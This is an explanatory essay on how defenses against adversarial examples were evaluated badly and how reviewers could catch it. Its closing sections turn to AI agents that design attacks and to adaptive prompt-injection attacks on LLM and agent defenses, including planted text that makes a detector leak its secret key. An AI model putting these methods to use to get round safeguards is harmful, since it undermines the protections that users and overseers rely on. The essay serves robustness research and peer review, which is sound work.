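The first comparison is the most convincing because Carlini used DEEPSEC's own network. The last two are weaker evidence of a fault in the code, since networks in earlier research may have been easier to attack.

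DEEPSEC tested defenses only on images that had already fooled the undefended network, which could reverse a comparison between attacks. LLC takes one gradient step toward the label that the network considers least likely, and ILLC takes several. Against DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training, LLC appeared to succeed 39 percent of the time and ILLC only 16.3 percent. But LLC had produced 134 such images from 1,000 attempts, and ILLC had produced 1,000. About 52 LLC images and 163 ILLC images therefore fooled the defended network.

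Carlini also pointed out that DEEPSEC allowed changes of up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn any image gray. He presented this critique as a poster at the same conference in 2019. The conference went on to accept AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024, both with results that the gray-image argument rules out.

### The DEEPSEC authors' reply

Carlini raised the main problems on DEEPSEC's GitHub page on February 26, 2019, before the conference. Its team replied from the account that owns the code.

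In the thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the team replied to the point about replayed images that the paper had stated its assumptions and considered an attacker who knows the network but not the defense. The team added that attacks designed for a particular defense depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove any such attack is the best possible. The second point is true, but it applies to any test of robustness and is no reason to leave these attacks out. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues advised authors to treat tests with an attacker who is unaware of the defense as a sanity check and put them in an appendix.

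Carlini then narrowed his request and suggested adding "transfer-only" to DEEPSEC's conclusions, so that readers would know the attacks had been transferred from another network. He thought this mattered because, before DEEPSEC had even been presented, a speaker at NDSS, another security conference, had quoted it to argue that existing defenses work in the white-box setting.

The team had a stronger answer to Carlini's criticism of the code. He had written that DEEPSEC did not appear able to attack a defended network directly. The team replied that, for most of the defenses, a user could do this by loading the defended model's file in place of the original.

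In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the DEEPSEC team defended averaging across attacks as a measure of "statistical" security. The team argued that people reasonably consider Windows 10 safer than Windows XP, although neither is perfectly secure. That comparison would support an average weighted by how often real attackers use each attack, but DEEPSEC's weights came from which attacks the team chose to include. By Carlini's count, about half the weight fell on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, 45 percent on attacks that limit the overall distance from the original image, and 5 percent on attacks that change few pixels.

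Carlini replied that accuracy under the strongest attack already shows which of two imperfect defenses is better, and gave 45 percent for Mądry's model and 9 percent for PixelDefend. These figures show that he had been a little careless when he wrote in the same thread that almost all the defenses in the study offered "0% robustness to any actual attack".

The clearest admission came in *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019). DEEPSEC had included unaltered images in adversarial training, although Aleksander Mądry's method uses only adversarial ones. The DEEPSEC team wrote that they had done this "carelessly" and promised to fix it quickly, though they doubted that it had weakened the model. Mądry joined the discussion and largely sided with Carlini, citing his own research in which mixing the two kinds of image made models less robust.

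DEEPSEC had also used a smaller network than Mądry recommended and trained it for 20 passes over the data instead of 83. The team said it gave every defense the same network and training time to keep the comparison fair. Mądry agreed that this could be valid, but only if the researchers adjusted the other settings to suit it. Otherwise, the test could severely weaken one defense without affecting the rest. DEEPSEC had ranked a simpler kind of adversarial training above Mądry's, which contradicted earlier results.

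Carlini checked four attacks and one defense, and found at least one significant flaw in each. He did not check the other 12 attacks and 12 defenses, so his critique doesn't show whether they were sound.

Carlini's own first figures needed correction too. In an unfinished draft on his website, he ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code, got a success rate of 38.3 percent, and called the difference from the published 30.4 percent statistically significant. For the finished critique, he ran the code 16 times and found an average of 32.7 percent with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which put the published figure well within one standard deviation of his average. He dropped the claim and instead criticized the DEEPSEC paper for not reporting how much its results varied. He also removed a remark that the paper's acceptance "seriously calls into question" the conference's ability to judge this kind of research.

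As of January 2026, DeepSec's project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, still offered "Version 0.0" for download. It invited users to report bugs but didn't mention the ones Carlini had reported. In the GitHub thread on adversarial training, the team had promised a fix but had not announced one there.

### Why breaks rarely lead to formal corrections

Publishers mainly correct papers through errata, which fix a mistake and leave the paper in place, and retractions, which warn readers not to rely on it. Neither fits a typical broken defense well. ME-Net's designers reported 35 percent accuracy under their attack, and Tramèr's team got the same result when they repeated it. The designers' mistake was the conclusion they drew about robustness from a correct measurement. Editors could reasonably see this as a normal scientific disagreement for later papers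 to settle, and a retraction might look like an accusation of misconduct.

That reasoning is much weaker for DEEPSEC and Sabre. The DEEPSEC team admitted using the wrong loss function, a mistake of the kind errata are meant to correct. Sabre's published results include one that no classifier can achieve. An editor could confirm either problem without deciding whose attack was better.

An erratum also usually depends on the authors, who have little to gain from it. For the defenses described so far, the only correction that looks formal is the erratum on stochastic activation pruning, which corrected the attackers' paper and appeared separately from it.

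Critics have therefore raised their objections through other available routes, none of which attaches a notice to the paper itself. Critics of DEEPSEC used GitHub, a preprint and a conference poster, which at least reached the same audience. For Sabre, Carlini appealed to the program chairs and then published a blog post.

A notice can be a single line. After Carlini and others wrote a fuller guide to testing defenses, he added a line in capital letters to the top of the page for his earlier *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), warning that the advice was out of date and naming the paper to read instead. The pages for DEEPSEC and thermometer encoding could carry a similar line without anyone having to agree on a retraction.

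Leaderboards handle corrections better because their maintainers can change a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack and adds results from attacks that outsiders designed for particular defenses. It also flags entries whose AutoAttack score may be unreliable. But it excludes defenses that use randomness, so it doesn't list a corrected accuracy for ME-Net, which draws a new random mask for every image.

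## What reviewers could have detected from a submission

A leaderboard such as RobustBench corrects a score only after publication. Reviewers could have caught many of the same flaws earlier, but what they would have needed differs from case to case:

| Defense | What gave the flaw away | What a reviewer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | A black-box attack did more damage than the white-box attack | The paper |
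| AI-Guardian and Sabre | Accuracy too high at large perturbation bounds | The paper |
| High-level Representation Guided Denoiser | The authors' attack ignored the denoiser | The paper |
| AmI | Detection rates that did not reproduce at the stated setting | The code |
| Detector with two opposing tests | PGD without its sign operation | The code |
| ME-Net | Accuracy more than halved once attackers averaged over 40 masks | A better attack |
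| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent when attackers targeted one class at a time | A better attack |
| DataSentinel | Planted text could make the detector return the secret key | A better attack |

This sorting benefits from hindsight, and some defenses could go in more than one group. A flaw visible in the paper shows only that the authors tested the defense badly, so reviewers would still not know how robust it was.

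### Warning signs in the paper

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines for reviewers as well as authors. They included a checklist item only if it would have revealed the flaws in several broken defenses they knew of. Most items require new experiments, but a reviewer can check a few from the results tables and graphs.

One warning sign is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. FGSM takes one gradient step and PGD takes many. An attacker who may take many steps can always stop after the first, so if PGD does worse than FGSM, the authors have probably set it up wrongly. The guidelines suggest plotting the attack's success against the number of steps, and the loss at each step for a single image. (They describe the loss as mostly falling, which is right for an attack that minimizes its own objective. Under PGD in its usual form, the model's loss should rise.)

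This sign can be a false alarm. In DEEPSEC's results, a one-step attack appeared to succeed more than twice as often as its iterative version, but only because the platform measured their success rates on different sets of images.

Another sign of a flawed evaluation is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, as with thermometer encoding. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because a white-box attack may succeed more often overall and still fail on images where the black-box attack succeeds. Authors can examine those images to look for the fault in their white-box attack.

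Reviewers can infer less from the absence of this sign when a defense uses randomness. According to the guidelines, gradient-free attacks, the usual black-box check, do poorly against randomized models.

Accuracy that stays high at large bounds is the easiest sign to interpret. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to plot accuracy against the bound and to extend the graph until the attack succeeds on every image. The gray-image argument gives a firm limit at 0.5, but high accuracy can be suspicious well below that. On CIFAR-10, for example, noise of 0.2 makes most pictures unrecognizable to people. MNIST has a similar limit for overall (ℓ2) distance, because the median distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9. No defense can force attackers to make a larger median change, since they could swap in the other digit.

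In many papers, the graph stops at the usual perturbation bound, where none of this is visible. A reviewer can ask the authors to extend it by running their existing attack with larger bounds.

The guidelines came too late for the ICLR 2018 defenses, but reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 could have used them. Carlini and colleagues called the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew of, doesn't satisfy every item, so reviewers who required every item would have rejected it. Carlini and colleagues also thought that some useless defenses would probably satisfy the whole checklist. The graph of accuracy against the perturbation bound has no obvious counterpart for language models, because attackers can usually write whatever they like.

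### Planting an adversarial example to test the attack

Even when none of these signs appears, a reviewer can't tell whether an attack failed because the defense is strong or the attack is weak. The 2019 guidelines suggested trying new attacks on models deliberately built to be breakable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a test that uses the defense itself.

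Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a way to show that a defense's evaluation is faulty without first breaking the defense. They compared a defense paper to a mathematical proof, which a referee can reject by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense, however, have had to produce working adversarial examples before anyone accepted that something was wrong.

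For an ordinary classifier, the test works as follows:

1. Take a test image. Make many copies with random changes well inside the perturbation bound, and at least one copy with a change that reaches the bound.
2. Run the copies through the defended network, stopping before its last layer, and record the values that come out.
3. Train a new last layer on those values. It must answer 0 for the original and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at the bound. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
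4. Run the paper's own attack on the network with its new last layer. The copies at the bound are adversarial examples by construction, so a good attack should find one.
5. Repeat this for many images. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The rounding defense from the first section shows why this works. The pixel starts at 0.52, the bound is 0.1, and the defense rounds to the nearest tenth. Copies within 0.05 of the original round to 0.5 or 0.6, while a copy at 0.42 rounds to 0.4, so the new last layer outputs 1 when the rounded value is below 0.45. Plain PGD still fails the test because its gradient is zero and it stays at 0.52. With the stand-in gradient, the attack reaches 0.43 in three steps and passes. This shows the tester that plain PGD can't evaluate this defense, even if the tester doesn't know whether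 the real classifier is vulnerable.

The tester also runs a random search with about as many guesses as the attack used. In the rounding example, at least one of three random guesses would round to 0.4 about 39 percent of the time. If random search does as well as the attack, a high score is weak evidence that the defense is robust.

If a defense includes a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack therefore has to find an example that the detector rejects.

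### Eleven of thirteen weak evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, including thermometer encoding and the output codes of Verma and Swami. The original evaluations of eleven defenses failed it. Other researchers had already broken all but two of those eleven.

One of the two was a 2021 training method by Sarkar and co-authors. The attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example on 96 percent of images. Zimmermann and colleagues then found in the code that the batch-normalization layers were still updating during the attack. These layers rescale values inside the network using running averages, which should stay fixed after training. Updating them changed the model while it was being attacked. When Zimmermann's group froze the layers and ran 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored a perfect 1.0, and the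 defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 percent to at most 1 percent.

The other was a detector by Yang and co-authors. Their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test because it targeted only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

In both cases the low score came first and led the researchers to the fault. A reviewer with the code could have obtained the score without any idea for a better attack. Authors could also report the score in the paper for reviewers without the code, who would have to trust that the test had been run properly.

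### Why a passing score does not prove robustness

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One was the evaluation of feature scattering, the defense that all three NeurIPS reviewers had doubted. Random guessing found the planted examples more than 75 percent of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder, so even a weak attack could pass.

The other was for a defense by Sen and co-authors. Their attack pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted, not from the true label. When the model had misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't expose this because its new last layer always classifies the original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compared this to software in which a component works but another part of the program calls it with the wrong inputs.

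Passing the test shows that an attack can find adversarial examples that the tester planted, but real ones may be harder to find. The test also replaces the last layer, so it may miss a fault there. Testers have some freedom over the difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the result with random guessing. Authors who want to pass could make the test too easy, and only the comparison with random guessing would show it.

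A failing score also has limits, because four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses failed the test too. They were good enough to refute the original claims, but a better attack might lower accuracy further. The scores did track attack strength on a defense by Mustafa and co-authors. PGD reduced that defense's accuracy to 32 percent, AutoAttack's version of PGD to 8 percent, and FAB, another attack in AutoAttack, to less than 1 percent. As the test got harder, the two PGD attacks missed more of the planted examples, while FAB kept finding them all.

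### Errors hidden in the gradient code

Some mistakes leave almost no trace in a paper. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) re-examined defenses based on diffusion purification. These defenses add random noise to an image, remove it in many small steps with an image generator, and then classify the result. Computing an exact gradient through all those steps takes too much memory, so attack code usually recomputes parts of the process as it goes. *DiffBreak* found faults in every earlier implementation of this method. In some, a rounding difference probably made the code run the generator at slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when cleaning the image.

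MimicDiffusion was the worst case. It builds the cleaned image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generator, so the attacker's gradient has to pass through the steering, which is itself based on a gradient. Standard software doesn't compute the gradient of a gradient unless the programmer requests it. The original evaluation didn't compute it, so the attack had no useful information about how to change the image.

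The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with the correct gradient and classified 128 cleaned copies of each image. Accuracy was 2.73 percent when one wrong answer among the 128 counted as a failure, which is a harsh standard for a randomized defense. A majority vote among the copies, which should help the defender, still gave only 25.78 percent.

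A reviewer would have needed working code to find this kind of flaw, and the code that papers link to is often hard to run. To build AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark of AI agents that attack defenses, Carlini and his co-authors collected 211 sufficiently different papers that proposed image defenses and had code online, but they could reproduce only 46. They couldn't get most of the others to work within a few hours, usually because the software libraries were out of date or the instructions were incomplete. Reviewers would probably have better luck because they see the code when it is new, but a few hours on one paper is a lot to ask of someone who has about four to review.

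### AutoAttack and a broken defense that scored 90.8 percent

Reviewers can ask for AutoAttack results without knowing how to attack a model. This would have helped with feature scattering and GAIRAT, but AutoAttack can also fail badly. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch, with very small weight updates. The denoiser barely changed images.

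Gradient attacks almost stopped working against this design, although nothing in it looks like gradient masking. The denoiser has no rounding step, and it includes a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow. Because the denoiser returns nearly the same image it receives, an attacker can get around it by making adversarial images for the classifier alone and then submitting them to the whole system.

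The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a bound of 8/255, using classifiers that already had some adversarial training. In the right-hand column, the defense picks one of three such classifiers at random each time.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
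| Adversarial images made without the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

With a single model, the gradient-free Square Attack exposes the problem. Adding a random choice makes Square Attack fail too, which removes the black-box warning sign. The adaptive attack in the last row used AutoAttack's own version of PGD, so the algorithm was strong enough once the researchers applied it to the right part of the system.

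AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomized model and suggests a version made for such models. Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The suggested version also leaves out Square Attack, which they added back for the test in the table.

The failure came from combining randomness with masked gradients, not from randomness alone. Three different adversarially trained models combined without denoisers kept between 29 and 47 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below their average when attacked separately with PGD.

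An alert reviewer might still have objected to the 90.8 percent, since the best CIFAR-10 model the researchers listed from RobustBench scored 71.1 percent. The accuracy of the models with denoisers also stayed above zero at a bound of 1, where an attacker can replace the whole image. But a version built from classifiers with no adversarial training scored 74 percent under AutoAttack, close enough to the record to look like ordinary progress, even though an adaptive attack reduced it to 5 percent.

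Boytsov and his co-authors built these models mainly to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses, so their results show how large the error can be, not how often it happens. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is an example from an actual defense paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) describes the defense's AutoAttack result as "high (but not implausible)", but an adaptive attack then broke the defense.

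### AI agents as attackers

If standard tools aren't enough, a reviewer needs someone who can design an attack. AI agents may now be able to do some of this work. In AutoAdvExBench, the best combination of agents broke 37 percent of real research defenses by mid-2025, up from 21 percent for the best agent in the March version.

The March results show where that agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 real implementations:

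| Stage | Defenses that got this far |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a standard format | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before any attack had begun. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. Both problems have more to do with software engineering than with attack skill, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. The attempts were cheap, costing $0.51 to $3.74 per defense depending on the model.

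The benchmark counts a defense as broken if attacks cut its accuracy to less than half its ordinary accuracy, regardless of the robustness claimed for it. Mądry's model, with roughly 87 percent ordinary accuracy and 44 percent under AutoAttack, would narrowly pass. A defense may therefore count as broken even if nothing in its paper has been refuted. Some of the defenses also had published attacks that the agents could have seen in training, although Carlini and his co-authors found that giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly help.

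By 2026, agents were also improving the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents including Claude Code and Codex received more than 30 existing attacks on language models and a program to score new ones. They then designed, coded, tested and revised new attacks without human involvement. Their best attack, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr's team had broken. The best earlier automated attack succeeded 82 percent of the time. The agents needed full access to the target and did much worse without the earlier attacks, so they were mostly building on what human researchers had already found. This reliance on known techniques is less of a drawback in peer review, since such techniques were enough to break all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study.

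*AutoDojo* (2026) tested prompt-injection defenses with an automated attack that adapts to each one. Five defenses had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack worked against four of them, but not the fifth, Progent.

A failed automated attack is as hard to interpret as any other failed attack. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense of the same name, tried AutoDojo's attack with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left this result out of its main adaptive tests on the grounds that the attack put too little pressure on the defense. It was right not to present the result as evidence of robustness, and it disclosed the decision in an appendix. But without the figures, a reviewer can't judge whether the attack was weak or the defense was strong.

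Attack skill is therefore probably much less scarce at review time than when Carlini complained about the shortage in 2020, at least for defenses that come with working code. A reviewer can also easily check whether an agent's attack succeeded. Getting anyone to run the attack may be harder. As late as November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) described adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents as "limited in scope". It discusses three recent defenses. WARD's developers had prepared for adaptive attacks in text, WebAgentGuard's had tested one fixed instruction aimed at their guard, and DeAction's had not considered attacks tailored to their defense.
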